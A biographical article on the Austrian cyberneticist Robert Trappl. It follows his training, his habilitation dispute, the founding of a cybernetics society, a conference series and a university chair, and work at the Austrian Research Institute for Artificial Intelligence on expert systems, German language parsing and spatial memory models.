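# Robert Trappl: from medical cybernetics in Vienna to the Austrian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence

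## Training in engineering, psychology and cybernetics, 1939 to 1971

Robert Trappl, born in Vienna in 1939, is an Austrian researcher in cybernetics and artificial intelligence (AI). Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines, centred on feedback. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named it in the 1940s. For thirty years Trappl held the University of Vienna's chair of medical cybernetics, which applies mathematical models, feedback theory and computing to physiology and medicine. He has also directed the Austrian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence (OFAI), a non-profit in Vienna that does contract research, since it opened in 1984.

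Trappl's career is interesting partly because few people had one like it. Cybernetics drew in engineers, physiologists and psychiatrists, but universities rarely created posts under that name. In Britain and the United States, researchers in cybernetics and AI competed for money and standing, while Trappl worked in both fields and saw no conflict between them.

Most of the record of Trappl's early years comes from Trappl himself. In *Kybernetik in Österreich* ("Cybernetics in Austria", 2008), Trappl and Albert Müller, a historian at the University of Vienna, cover the whole period in a long interview. Trappl also wrote a short memoir for the fiftieth-anniversary volume of the Institute for Advanced Studies (IHS) in Vienna, where he spent 1963 to 1966. He began it by asking readers to excuse probable inaccuracies, since the events had happened about fifty years earlier.

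### What cybernetics offered a student

The Viennese physicist Heinz von Foerster took part in the beginnings of cybernetics in America. Foerster (2003) recalled that a group began meeting every year in New York in the late 1940s to discuss "circular causal and feedback mechanisms". Its members included Wiener, the neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch and Claude Shannon, the inventor of information theory. In circular causation, an effect acts back on its own cause. Trappl told Müller that his education had taught him the usual schemes of cause and effect. He knew that feedback existed, but nobody had shown him how to handle it formally.

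The formal treatment makes it possible to calculate in advance, from the structure of a feedback loop, whether the loop will be stable. As an illustration, suppose a thermostat that can both heat and cool a room corrects the temperature once a minute. If the room is x degrees too warm, the thermostat lowers the temperature by k times x, which leaves the room (1 − k)x degrees too warm. With k = 0.5, a room that starts 4 degrees too warm goes to 2, 1 and then 0.5 degrees, and settles. With k = 2.5, it goes from 4 to −6, then to 9 and −13.5, because each correction overshoots by more than the last. The room settles only if k is between 0 and 2.

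Trappl also found that cybernetics gave a workable meaning to finality, the old philosophical term for goal-directed behaviour. A thermostat returns a room to its set temperature after a disturbance, yet every step in the process is ordinary cause and effect.

Trappl said he "devoured" the work of W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who had moved into cybernetics. Ashby built his theory on homeostasis, the process by which an organism keeps vital quantities such as body temperature within the limits it needs to survive. Trappl liked to point out that the French physiologist Claude Bernard had anticipated this principle in the nineteenth century, when he called a constant internal environment the condition of a free life.

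Ashby also proposed ultrastability, which deals with a system whose feedback is wrongly set. If an installer leaves the thermostat at k = 2.5, the temperature in an ordinary system swings ever more widely. An ultrastable system has a second loop, in which a switch changes k to a new random value whenever the temperature departs from its target by more than some limit, say 10 degrees. If the new value also fails, the temperature passes the limit again and the switch changes k again. The switching stops only when a value brings the room back within the limit and holds it there, so nobody has to know the right setting beforehand. Ashby offered the scheme as a model of how a nervous system could adapt by trial and error.

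Random search can take a very long time when a system must get many things right at once. Twenty two-way switches, for example, have more than a million joint settings, and it may be that only one of them works. Ashby's answer was multistability, in which many ultrastable parts are only loosely connected, so that each can settle without upsetting the rest. Trappl named ultrastability and multistability when he explained to Müller what had attracted him. He was "completely indifferent" to whether people called the subject cybernetics or systems research, the study of how parts interact to form a whole.

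Vienna's one established figure in this area was Heinz Zemanek, an engineer at the Technical University. He had rebuilt the machines of William Grey Walter, a British neurophysiologist known for small robots that imitated simple animal behaviour, and had presented Shannon's theory of communication to Austrian audiences in the 1950s. According to Müller, Zemanek nevertheless described himself as rather isolated there. By the later 1960s the audience was wider. In *Information und Kommunikation*, Moser and Schmidt (1968) collected the papers of the 1967 university weeks at Alpbach, an annual gathering in the Tyrol, and gave the first part of the book to cybernetics, logic and linguistics. Zemanek's paper dealt with the differing conceptions of cybernetics, which suggests that its meaning was still unsettled.

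### Engineering, computers and the social sciences

Trappl began at the Technical University, where he attended Zemanek's lectures on digital and analogue computers. Analogue computers, which engineers still used then, represent quantities by continuously varying voltages instead of digits. He also saw Zemanek's own computer, the Mailüfterl ("May breeze"), in operation. Zemanek developed it with a group of students between 1954 and 1959, and IEEE Computer Society's *Heinz Zemanek* describes it as one of the earliest fully transistorised computers in Europe. In 1961 Zemanek left to direct a new IBM laboratory in Vienna.

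In the same year Trappl took a programming course at IBM on the 1620, a small scientific computer. The first week covered machine code, the numerical instructions that a processor executes. The second covered Fortran II, an early high-level language that let programmers write something close to algebraic formulas, which the computer then translated into machine code. Trappl remembered moving from one to the other as fascinating.

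Accounts of his engineering qualification differ. OFAI's *Robert Trappl*, a profile on the institute's website, lists him as "Ingenieur (BEng)" in electrical engineering, and Aarhus University repeated this in a speaker's biography. Trappl mentioned to Müller only the first state examination at the Technical University, which then completed the first part of an Austrian degree course. The two accounts need not conflict, because "Ingenieur" is also a professional title in Austria that graduates of technical secondary schools can obtain after some years of practice.

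He then studied psychology at the University of Vienna, with astronomy as his minor subject. OFAI attributes the choice to a lasting interest in the human mind, which one can study through introspection, by observing behaviour or examining the brain, and later also by building models. This retrospective description makes his path look more planned than Trappl's own stories do.

Trappl entered the social sciences by chance. In June 1963 a fellow student, Erich Raab, took him to a statistics lecture by Slavtscho Sagoroff, who was recruiting for a newly founded institute, the IHS. Sagoroff offered Trappl an assistant's post on the spot at 6,000 schillings a month, but changed the offer to a scholar's place at 3,000 when he learned that Trappl had not yet graduated. Trappl's student grant was 800 schillings. According to EDGE Funders, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and the economist Oskar Morgenstern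 had initiated the IHS with help from the Ford Foundation.

In the first year, Trappl heard visiting teachers he could hardly have heard elsewhere in Vienna. Lazarsfeld taught the new methods of empirical social research. Trappl found the philosopher Herbert Feigl, a former member of the Vienna Circle, a welcome contrast to the Christian metaphysics then taught at the university. Wassily Leontief, later a Nobel laureate, taught him input-output analysis, which tabulates how much each industry buys from every other and uses matrix algebra to calculate the total production needed to meet a given final demand. It was the first application of matrices outside physics that Trappl had seen.

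He already knew more mathematics than most of the group. When lecturers complained that many scholars could not follow them, Sagoroff told Trappl to teach an introductory course in formal methods and to examine the participants, whose stipends would depend on passing. Trappl did not want to fail his colleagues, most of whom were his friends. As he wrote in his IHS memoir, he solved the problem "in the Austrian way" by holding an oral examination of sorts and reporting that everyone had passed, and no lecturer complained again.

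Trappl completed a diploma in sociology at the institute and wrote his doctoral dissertation in psychology there. He considered these years decisive for his later advancement because they introduced him to the methods of several disciplines. In 1969, by then in a medical faculty, he published a paper that used forecasting techniques from econometrics to predict the success of treatment for a particular disease. He earned a master's degree in business administration in 2012.

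### From brain recordings to the medical faculty

While still a student in the early 1960s, Trappl gave talks on systems and modelling to the Austrian Society for Biophysics. There he met Hellmuth Petsche, a lecturer who worked at the university's Institute for Brain Research and invited Trappl to join him. Petsche had single-channel recordings of brain activity, each carrying the signal from one place. Trappl supplied the formal side and helped to turn the separate recordings into graphic displays of brain activity. They published the method in the journal *Experientia*. Trappl described it as new, though very simple by later standards.

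In 1966 Trappl became an assistant at the Institute of General and Comparative Physiology, in the medical faculty. About two years later he began a lecture course on cybernetics, which he called "Systems Theory of Physiology" because one of the professors objected to the word "cybernetics". A year later he was able to rename it "Introduction to Biocybernetics". In 1969 he helped found the Austrian Society for Cybernetic Studies.

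A university career required the habilitation, a qualification above the doctorate that confers the right to teach a subject independently. The medical faculty had until then granted it only to physicians and a very few chemists. Trappl, a psychologist, first planned to apply in biocybernetics and biostatistics. The head of the institute for medical statistics told him that he would soon put forward his own candidates and did not want another habilitation in the field. Trappl and a friend came up with "bioinformatics" as a substitute, which Trappl defined as information processing in living beings. The head of the institute accepted the word the next day. Trappl's use of the term was unrelated to the present discipline of that name, which analyses biological data by computer.

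University politics was a more serious obstacle. Trappl had been deputy chairman of the central committee of the national students' union from 1963 to 1965. In 1968 he joined a parliamentary commission on university reform, representing the assistants. Its 24 members included professors, assistants, students and members of parliament. The commission collapsed when the professors walked out. The science minister, Hertha Firnberg, then asked a small group under Heinz Fischer, who later became president of Austria, to draft a reform. Trappl said the group had six members in the Trappl and Müller interview, but eight in his memoir. Firnberg published the draft for discussion but distanced herself from its more radical proposals at the press conference.

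Before Trappl applied for his habilitation, his superior advised him to speak to a professor, whom Trappl did not name to Müller. The professor talked for a while about Venice, then threw the blue booklet with the reform draft on the table. He said that after working on that, Trappl need not bother to apply and should go to the Technical University or somewhere else. Trappl concluded that he had to apply at once, and did so.

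The professor then argued in a faculty meeting that Trappl's field was not one of the faculty's subjects. The dean asked the science ministry whether the field counted as a scientific discipline, and the official responsible, Otruba, ruled that it did. After the usual expert review, Trappl received his habilitation in biocybernetics and bioinformatics in 1971. He called himself, "so to speak", the first person in Austria with a habilitation in cybernetics.

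Trappl described the academic objection as a cover for political hostility. He may well have been right, but his is the only account, and one detail in it complicates that reading. Otruba, the official who settled the question, had worked with him in the drafting group on the project that caused the quarrel. The ruling decided only whether the subject existed as a discipline, and the reviewers still had to judge the work.

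### The pointing study

For his habilitation thesis, Trappl asked people to point repeatedly at any of nine circles, as randomly as they could, and analysed the sequences with information theory. By his account, the degree of randomness distinguished healthy, neurotic and psychotic subjects: "the more normal you are, the more random you are". He did the calculations on the medical faculty's computer and called in an additional reviewer to check the mathematics.

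The basic measure in such an analysis is Shannon's entropy, the average uncertainty about the next choice, in bits. If pᵢ is the proportion of choices that fall on circle i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where the sum runs over all the circles. A person who uses all nine equally often scores log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, the highest possible value. A person who uses only three, equally often, scores log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

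Entropy in this form does not depend on the order of the choices. Someone who repeatedly points at the circles in order from first to ninth also uses each equally often and scores the full 3.17 bits, although an observer could predict every move. Detecting this pattern requires counting pairs of successive choices and calculating how uncertain the next choice is once the previous one is known. This conditional entropy equals the entropy of the pairs minus the entropy of the single choices. The fixed cycle contains only nine different pairs, all equally common, so its conditional entropy is 3.17 − 3.17 = 0 bits. Random pointing produces 81 equally common pairs, which gives 6.34 − 3.17 = 3.17 bits.

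The following cases are illustrative and do not come from Trappl's data.

| Way of pointing | Entropy of single choices (bits) | Entropy of next choice, given the last (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| All nine circles, at random | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Three circles only, at random | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| All nine equally often, but each followed by one of only three others | 3.17 | 1.58 |
| Fixed cycle through all nine | 3.17 | 0 |

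The length of the sequence also affects how random it looks. With 180 choices, each of the 81 possible pairs would occur only about twice on average, and some would be missing by chance, so even a random series would look somewhat ordered. Groups are therefore comparable only if their members made about the same number of choices.

The psychologist Erich Mittenecker had already introduced such a task in 1958, a pointing test with nine unlabelled circles. Two years later he reported that healthy, neurotic and schizophrenic groups differed considerably in how much each choice depended on the previous one, but not in how evenly they used the circles. The usual explanation is that people trying to point at random fall into small routines that they must constantly suppress, and some illnesses weaken that control. Trappl's result fits this finding, which makes it more believable but less original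 than it sounds in the interview. He did not tell Müller how his own analysis differed from Mittenecker's.

The result of the thesis is known from Trappl's own summary, in which he gave neither the number of people tested nor their scores. The size of the differences and the overlap between the groups are therefore unclear. Whether such a test could help diagnose an individual patient depends on that overlap, since two groups can differ clearly on average while many of their members score the same.

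## A society, a conference and a university chair for cybernetics, 1969 to 1983

The habilitation allowed Trappl to teach cybernetics but did not give him a professorship or an institute. Austria's first organisation for the subject was founded in 1969, helped by the enthusiasm of Josef Klaus, the conservative chancellor from 1964 to 1970. Klaus cited Wiener and Ashby in a book about his time in office and wrote that the "cybernetisation of humanity" was approaching rapidly. Around 1968 he took private lessons from Zemanek every morning before work, and he finished the course by writing a small Fortran program that ran. Müller told this story in the Trappl and Müller interview and thought it unlikely that top politicians in other countries had done anything similar.

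### The Society

Klaus had set up a working group on cybernetics within Aktion 20, his programme for bringing academics into politics. The statistician Gerhard Bruckmann was supposed to lead it, but in practice Trappl "somehow" took over. Forty years later, Trappl could not recall the details.

Trappl modelled the Austrian Society for Cybernetic Studies ("the Society", or OSGK from its German initials) on the Austrian atomic energy society, which was then very successful and ran a research centre at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. He read its statutes and borrowed its structure and the form of its name. The Society marked its founding in 1969 with a series of lectures in Vienna's Museum of the 20th Century. Klaus opened the series, and Zemanek was one of the main speakers.

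Klaus told Trappl that he could imagine support of about ten million schillings a year. But Klaus lost the 1970 election to the Socialist Bruno Kreisky. Trappl went to the ministry, where Leopold Gratz, who was still responsible for science, told him to write an application. The Society received 200,000 schillings. That would have paid fewer than three assistants for a year at the 6,000 schillings a month that the IHS had first offered Trappl in 1963. The Society rented rooms as a subtenant, first from an institute for educational research and later from a private householder in the Schottengasse.

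Trappl maintained that the founding was not political. The people he named were Hans Millendorfer, who built econometric models; Alfred Locker, who worked at Seibersdorf and pursued cybernetics in his spare time; and the statistician Adolf Adam, founding rector of the university in Linz. Norbert Rozsenich, a mathematician who had also worked on Firnberg's university reform, soon joined them. Firnberg later brought him into her ministry, so the society, which had begun under a conservative chancellor, also had contacts in the next government. In the long run, these mattered more than the lost millions.

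At about the same time, Trappl started three other associations, one of them for systems research. Its five members met at an inn on the Schafberg mountain and wrote the first membership certificates on beer mats.

The Society's charter, quoted in IFSR's *Austrian Society for Cybernetic Studies*, committed it to studying the theory of cybernetics and its technical, economic and social applications, and to teaching its methods, "especially in electronic data processing". It offered seminars, attended mostly by people from firms, banks, universities and ministries. By 1994 it had also invited 253 scientists to lecture. According to OSGK, research contracts eventually paid for most of its work.

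One early research project was a computer simulation of the Austrian health-care system. A government can use such a model to test changes, for example to the number of hospital beds, before making them. OFAI listed the project among the "dangerous ones" and added that nobody had wanted to know the results. It meant this as a joke and gave no date or findings, so it is unclear whether the results were politically awkward or the model simply failed to interest anyone.

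### The European Meeting

Around 1970 Francis de Paula Hanika, a man of about seventy with a slight English accent, rang Trappl to say that he was now in Vienna and "full of energy". He had come from Cambridge University and had spent ten years as a professor in Khartoum, where he built up a department of management science. His article *Khartoum Revisited* appeared in a journal of management studies in 1968. Trappl credited him with the ideas for organising a congress, and some of Hanika's wording was still in the programme in 2008.

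The organisers had no idea who would come. Other conferences were already called world congresses, but the Society chose the name "European Meeting on Cybernetics and Systems Research". Trappl reasoned that "meeting" would be a respectable name even for twenty people, and that somebody was bound to come from abroad. In the 2008 interview he said that over a hundred people had attended in 1972, whereas OFAI's anniversary account gives "more than eighty". The earlier account is perhaps safer, though both are recollections, and both figures are higher than the organisers had feared. The speakers included Gordon Pask, an English cyberneticist known for his teaching machines, which adapted to the learner.

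In the preface to OSGK's *Cybernetics and Systems '98* (1998), the proceedings of the fourteenth meeting, Trappl recalled that in 1972 the organisers knew of only one other conference in the field, at Namur in Belgium. From 1972 on, the European Meeting took place in Austria every two years. By 1982 the proceedings, Trappl's *Cybernetics and systems research* (1982), ran to 986 pages. The proceedings were not a commercial success, and OFAI joked that the Society had to change publishers each time one realised it could only lose money.

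In 1994 the meeting drew 408 scientists from 42 countries, who heard 238 papers. OFAI called it the world's leading conference on the subject. This is an organiser's claim, but few other conferences can have had such reach. Growth after that was uneven. The 1998 proceedings contained 151 papers by 300 authors from 37 countries, including 54 authors from Austria. The 2002 meeting had 500 participants and 192 papers, according to *Conferences* (2003), a notice in the journal *Kybernetes*.

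The drop between 1994 and 1998 counts against Trappl's claim in the 1998 preface that cybernetics was enjoying a revival. He attributed the revival partly to the fashion for the prefix "cyber", which the novelist William Gibson had started with "cyberspace". He also pointed out that popular research topics such as autonomous agents and simple robots went back to the work of Grey Walter and other cyberneticists, and he thought that a more complicated world made people look for models to explain it. His evidence included a growing number of conferences, which could also explain why fewer papers came to Vienna.

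The programme was broad. OSGK's *EMCSR'94 European Meeting on Cybernetics and Systems Research* (1994) announced lectures by the philosopher Margaret Boden on AI and creativity and by Stephen Grossberg on neural networks. Stuart Umpleby spoke on second-order cybernetics, which treats the observer as part of the system being observed. The 2006 meeting had 15 symposia, on subjects including management, mathematical biology and software agents with emotions. *18th European Meeting on Cybernetics and Systems Research* (2007) reported that the rectors of Vienna's general and medical universities welcomed the participants and that two federal ministers opened the meeting.

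Trappl chaired all twenty meetings up to 2010. Wolfgang Hofkirchner then took over the series from him on behalf of the Bertalanffy Center for the Study of Systems Science in Vienna, according to the centre's *European Meetings on Cybernetics and Systems Research*.

### How the chair came about

A society and a conference could keep attention on cybernetics but could not give it a permanent post, and in the West it seldom got one. Trappl thought cybernetics had flourished mainly in the communist states. In East Berlin, the philosopher Georg Klaus presented it as the science that would make a planned economy work, and Viktor Glushkov's cybernetics institute in Kiev had about 1,200 staff. In England, Pask and the management theorist Stafford Beer worked through private companies. Grey Walter had a secure position at a neurological institute, though not under the name of cybernetics.

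One reason Müller gave was that the subject cut across disciplines, so researchers could pursue parts of it in many existing departments. He also noted that AI had split off in the mid-1950s and that the American military stopped paying for cybernetics around 1970. The best-known cybernetics laboratory in the United States was the Biological Computer Laboratory, which Heinz von Foerster founded at the University of Illinois in 1957/58. In *A Brief History of the BCL*, Müller noted that the laboratory closed after Foerster retired and suggested that its fate had depended closely on his.

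In 1974 Trappl became an associate professor in Vienna, in a new type of post open to anyone who had a habilitation and headed a department, however small. The dean of the medical faculty, Auerswald, then proposed a full professorship of medical cybernetics. The faculty agreed and sent the request to the science ministry, where it joined at least ten others.

Trappl used the 1976 European Meeting to get round the queue. The Society had invited Firnberg to open the meeting, and organisers at the time customarily drafted the minister's speech. Trappl remembered that at a congress of psychoanalysts in Vienna, in 1971 he thought, she had announced a professorship for the congress president, Hans Strotzka, as a gift to the gathering. He therefore wrote into her speech that she was delighted to grant the faculty's request for a chair of medical cybernetics. An official laughed and promised to show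 it to her. By Trappl's account, Firnberg laughed too, said that Trappl was behind it again, and left the passage in.

On the opening day the ministry rang to say that the minister could not come. Trappl asked for the speech by fax, which was still rare, ran to the university with it and read it out himself. The ministry then only had to carry out what it had announced. He took up the chair on 5 September 1977.

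The story comes from Trappl himself, who may have polished it. If it is accurate, the speech got the request past competing ones, but the medical faculty had already voted for the chair. Only a few years earlier, one of the faculty's professors had tried to keep the subject out altogether. A state professorship also gave cybernetics a more secure base than Pask's company or Foerster's laboratory had, because it did not depend on customers or military grants.

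### The university institute

At first the Institute of Medical Cybernetics had only a letter appointing Trappl as its head. The university's director knew of rooms in the Schottenstift, a Benedictine abbey in the city centre, and wrote to ask for them. Three months later the abbey had still not answered. Trappl telephoned the abbot, who told him that the Church reckoned in other dimensions of time. Trappl replied that the Church had lost three months' rent, and within days he heard that the lease was ready.

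He began with one assistant and a half-time secretary, and the institute grew considerably over the next few years. It worked with hospital clinics and physiologists to develop programs for prognosis and analyse electrical signals from the body. The Society remained useful to him for projects unrelated to medicine.

The institute also worked on expert systems, programs that apply specialists' knowledge to individual cases. *Knowledge Structure Definition for an Expert System in Primary Medical Care*, a 1981 paper by Horn, Buchstaller and Trappl, described the groundwork for a system that would advise general practitioners. Patients arrive at a first consultation with vague complaints, and the doctor, with few tests at hand, usually reaches only a suspected diagnosis. The doctor must still decide whether to treat, wait, order a special examination or send the patient to hospital at once. The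 first task is to spot a dangerous course of disease that treatment could still prevent.

MYCIN, a well-known program of the time, stored medical knowledge as if-then rules. Horn and his colleagues thought it extremely difficult to express in rules how diseases are ordered by their place in the body, or how bodily systems malfunction. They instead used a network in which labelled links connected points representing signs and symptoms, diseases, diagnostic procedures or treatments.

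Their example was the immobilisation of an injured limb. The entry listed the type of treatment as physiotherapy, the risk as minimal, the cost as low and the usual duration as two to six weeks. Links connected it to the conditions it might treat, including sprains, fractures and burns, and to rare side effects such as pressure sores. Another link marked phlebothrombosis, a blood clot in a vein, as a strong reason against immobilisation.

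The planned system would use separate small procedures, each of which followed only the links it needed. Suppose a patient with a sprained ankle also has a clot in a vein. One procedure would follow the treatment link from the sprain and find immobilisation. Another would check for reasons against immobilisation, find the clot and warn the doctor. Restricting the links was meant to keep the search manageable. If every point had ten links, following all of them for four steps would produce 10,000 paths, while following only two would produce 16.

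KSDS, the program in the 1981 paper, defined the form of all these entries. It listed the permitted values for each item, so it could reject an implausible entry. The type of a treatment, for example, had to be one of eight, including medication, surgery and advice. If the team later found that an important kind of information was missing, they could add a new item and KSDS would rearrange the existing entries to fit. This was the program's main attraction, because its designers did not expect to foresee everything a general practitioner would need.

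Horn and colleagues were already using KSDS to build the knowledge base, but they reported no trial with patients. They presumed the first consultation procedures would do worse than a doctor and hoped to improve them step by step. Meanwhile, Trappl was considering a more contentious use of computers in medicine. Rudall (1981), in *Contemporary Cybernetics*, announced a paper in which Trappl asked whether computer psychotherapy was "acceptable, feasible, advisable?"

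The institute added "and Artificial Intelligence" to its name in 1984. It kept its field but changed universities on 1 January 2004, when a reform of Austrian higher education turned the University of Vienna's medical faculty into a separate institution, the Medical University of Vienna. OSGK's *Call for Papers* (2003) for the 2004 European Meeting, sent out in April 2003, listed Trappl's department under the University of Vienna. OSGK's *EMCSR 2004* (2004), an announcement for the same meeting from March 2004, listed the department under the new university.

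Sources give either 2006 or 2007 as the year Trappl retired. The later year fits better, since he counted exactly thirty years from his appointment to 5 September 2007, and OFAI also credits him with thirty years as full professor. His chair was secure throughout, but successors were slow to emerge. In his 1998 preface, Trappl wrote that for more than twenty years nobody had applied for a habilitation in medical cybernetics at the Vienna medical faculty. Gerold Porenta was the first to apply, in 1996, and he succeeded.

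### The International Federation for Systems Research

Through the Society, Trappl also helped organise the field internationally. On 12 March 1980 the Society founded the International Federation for Systems Research (IFSR) together with the American-based Society for General Systems Research and the Dutch Systeemgroep Nederland. The Austrian science ministry supported the project, according to Gerhard Chroust, a professor in Linz who was the federation's secretary general for many years. George Klir, the president of the American-based society, became the federation's first president, Trappl its vice-president, and Gerard de Zeeuw of the Dutch group its secretary and treasurer.

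Chroust's later account, *Preserving the History of Systems Science*, calls these the only three systems-oriented societies of the time. That is hard to accept if a cybernetics society like Vienna's counts, since the association behind the Namur conference was older. The federation was small at first, with 12 member societies by 1986. It kept them in touch mainly through a printed newsletter with a calendar of conferences. The first issue, in autumn 1981, had a print run of 4,000.

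The federation's membership reached 45 by 2016. Full members then paid 120 euros and affiliates nothing (Chroust, 2016, *Useful Information about the IFSR*), so dues could have brought in at most 5,400 euros. The federation kept its legal seat in Austria, where its board met every two years, and the German text of its constitution was the binding one.

Trappl succeeded Klir as president. The IFSR's list of past presidents has him starting in 1984 and Gerrit Broekstra following in 1988, while other accounts date his start to 1986. The federation's own list deserves more weight, but it could be wrong, because the same web page dates the IFSR's founding to 1981, the year it acquired legal status under Austrian law.

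## Founding and directing OFAI, 1984 to 2026

In 1984 the Austrian government adopted a programme to promote microelectronics and information processing, with artificial intelligence as one of its main areas. *OFAI* (2005), a profile on the website of the European research project MindRACES, describes OFAI as the programme's "key institute" for AI. Neither OFAI nor Trappl explained why the government had included AI. Other governments were investing in it, and Austria may simply have followed them. Japan, for example, had begun its Fifth Generation project in 1982 to develop computers that could reason and understand ordinary language.

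Accounts differ on who initiated the institute. In its 1994 anniversary account, OFAI wrote that the science ministry had invited the Society to found it because the Society was known for its AI research. In the Trappl and Müller interview, Trappl said that there had been "a series of talks" and that "we" then decided to found an institute through the Society. Both can be true, since an invitation may follow talks. The Society probably at least encouraged the invitation, as it had old contacts in the ministry and Trappl had taken the initiative before, drafting the announcement of his own chair eight years earlier.

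### Two institutes under one director

OFAI is legally part of the Society, and clients and funding bodies pay it for particular projects or for advice. When the university institute added AI to its name in 1984, the university also extended Trappl's teaching authorisation to cover the subject. The government programme provided for close links between the two institutes, and Trappl headed both.

Some staff worked at both OFAI and Trappl's university department. According to the Medical University of Vienna's *ao.Univ.Prof. Dr. Georg Dorffner*, Dorffner became a research assistant at OFAI in 1985 and then left to study in the United States. He was an assistant professor in Trappl's department from 1987 to 1995 and led OFAI's group for neural computation and robotics from 1987 to 2007. He obtained his habilitation in 1994 with a thesis on artificial neural networks (programs loosely modelled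 on connected nerve cells) and their use in medicine. One of his European projects, SIESTA, developed a new standard for analysing sleep recordings, and in 2002 he founded The Siesta Group, a sleep-analysis company.

Trappl's staff did most of the technical work. dblp's *1st ÖGAI 1985*, a bibliographic record of an Austrian AI conference held in Vienna that September, lists two papers on the language system VIE-LANG, written by Dorffner, Harald Trost and Ernst Buchberger. Gerhard Widmer and Werner Horn presented VIE-PCX, an expert-system shell for personal computers. A shell supplies the machinery for drawing conclusions and the user adds the knowledge, so the same shell can be used to diagnose engines or diseases. Trappl's own paper was about technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely effects on society.

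Widmer later turned to music. At the anniversary celebration in November 1994 he demonstrated programs that learned musical expression, such as where to slow down or play a note more loudly, from examples played to them. A printed score leaves much of this to the performer. According to OFAI's *News*, the institute helped to develop technology that matched the notes in a score to the corresponding moments in a performance, and the Royal Concertgebouw Orchestra used it around 2013 in an electronic magazine about Beethoven's Third Symphony.

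### Getting a computer to understand German

VIE-LANG was older than OFAI. Ingeborg Steinacker and Trost worked on it in the university department, in a project on medical applications that Trappl supervised and the Austrian Science Fund (FWF) paid for. *Parsing German* (Steinacker and Trost, 1982) described how VIE-LANG turned a sentence directly into a representation of its meaning. It used information about grammar and meaning throughout, whereas many programs worked out the grammar of the whole sentence before its meaning.

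It had two stores of knowledge. The first was a network of concepts in which each action had roles such as agent, object and goal, and each role accepted only certain kinds of filler. The second was a dictionary in which every sense of a word had tests and instructions to follow if the sentence passed them.

Steinacker and Trost used the verb *gehen* as an example. In "Ich gehe in den Park" it means to walk, but in "Der Bus geht nach Wien" it means that the bus is bound for Vienna. The program read the second sentence from left to right, as follows:

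1. It recognised "der Bus" as a noun phrase, built a representation of a bus and stored it until it found the verb.
2. At "geht" it looked up the senses of the verb. Walking required a living subject, so the bus failed that test. The other sense required a means of public transport, and the bus passed.
3. It recognised "nach Wien" as a phrase of place and entered Vienna as the destination.

If a sentence did not yet pass a test, the program tried again as more words came in. It treated the test as failed only at the end of the sentence.

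German often keeps an essential part of the verb until the end, which makes this kind of left-to-right reading risky. In "Mein Bruder hat das Buch ... gelesen" ("my brother has read the book"), the program first interpreted "hat" as meaning that the brother owned the book. When it reached "gelesen", it had to replace owning with reading. It could still reuse its representation of the book, which it had built separately, because a book can be read as well as owned. A program that kept grammar and meaning apart would have had to redo more work.

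The method depended on people writing suitable tests for each sense of each word. Steinacker and Trost illustrated it with six sentences and did not report how often it worked on others. Trost and Buchberger's 1985 conference paper dealt with an obvious next problem, how VIE-LANG could acquire knowledge.

The two men also worked on a more practical system. OFAI's project page *Datenbank-DIALOG* describes a program that the institute developed with a Viennese software company between 1985 and 1988, with money from the government's microelectronics programme. Databases normally require queries in a formal language such as SQL. To get the names of all customers in Graz, for example, a user has to specify the customer table, the name column and the condition that the town is Graz. Datenbank-DIALOG let users type the question in fairly free German and translated it into SQL. It also corrected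 spelling mistakes, and the developers adapted it to several kinds of computer and several subjects. Trost, Buchberger and colleagues presented the system in *DATENBANK-DIALOG* (1987), which Trappl did not co-author.

### The project on mental maps

Trappl was more directly involved in a later project on how people and animals remember places, which he led from April 2013 to February 2017. Thomas Madl, who also publishes as Tamas Madl, was the main researcher, and Paolo Petta of OFAI cooperated with them (OFAI, 2013). Trappl co-wrote several of the papers with Madl and researchers in Manchester and Memphis. Madl was their first author and completed a doctoral thesis on the subject at Manchester in 2016, so he probably did most of the detailed work.

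The project began with place cells, nerve cells in a brain region called the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular place. A rat has poor eyesight and only a rough sense of how far it has moved. Madl, Franklin and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian Integration of Information in Hippocampal Place Cells*, proposed that these cells combine such sources of information in a nearly optimal way, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. For two independent estimates of position, x₁ and x₂, with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, the standard rule is

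x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Suppose the rat estimates from its sense of movement that it is 100 cm from a wall, with a typical error of 20 cm, and from vision that it is 130 cm away, with a typical error of 10 cm. Vision gets four times the weight, so the combined estimate is 124 cm. Its typical error is about 9 cm, smaller than that of either source alone.

Madl, Franklin and colleagues tested their model on recordings from rats, predicting where cells would fire in one enclosure using settings taken only from three others. This is a fairer test than fitting the model to data it has already used. *Correction* (2015), which put mislabelled images in the right order, reports that the model explained 60% of the variation in firing on average. Still, a good match does not prove that the cells perform this calculation, since other mechanisms could produce similar firing.

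According to the final report on the project's FWF page, a simple model of this kind matched human performance in small indoor spaces but failed on whole towns, where people made much smaller errors. The researchers therefore added a form of replay. Place cells sometimes fire again after an animal has left the place they represent, and the extended model used such moments to correct earlier estimates, much as a taxi driver who sees a familiar landmark might realise where he took a wrong turn.

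According to *LIDA*, OFAI's page on the project, the team originally planned to put the model into a physical robot, a PR2. They instead used a simulated Atlas robot and rebuilt hundreds of cities in virtual reality for it to explore. The robot learned the home towns of more than 240 people and made errors comparable to theirs. This was a demanding test of memory, but a simulation omits some of the difficulties a physical robot would face on a street.

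The team also wanted to predict which buildings belong together in a person's memory. Madl, Franklin and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Structure of Spatial Representations*, collected data online about 149 cities. In the first experiment, 152 participants each chose five familiar buildings in one city and placed them on a blank screen, which let the researchers check that each person had a mental map. Participants then recalled the whole list several times, usually from a different starting building. If they always named two buildings together, the researchers assigned both to the same part of the mental map.

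Distance alone did not explain the groups. Madl and his colleagues therefore calculated a "psychological" distance that also took account of appearance and purpose, with weights that differed from person to person. With only physical distance s and difference in purpose f, the simplest version is

d = √(wₛ·Δs² + w_f·Δf²)

For example, a café may be 100 metres from a house and 300 metres from a second café. Suppose one unit of s is 100 metres and a house differs from a café by one unit of f. For someone who gives s a weight of 1 and f, the difference in purpose, a weight of 0, the house is at distance 1 and the second café at distance 3, so this person groups the first café with the house. For someone who gives f a weight of 16 instead, the house is at distance 4.1 and the second café is still at 3, so this person groups the two cafés together. The researchers learned each person's weights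 from some neighbourhoods and predicted the groups in others. A more flexible formula based on probabilities worked best.

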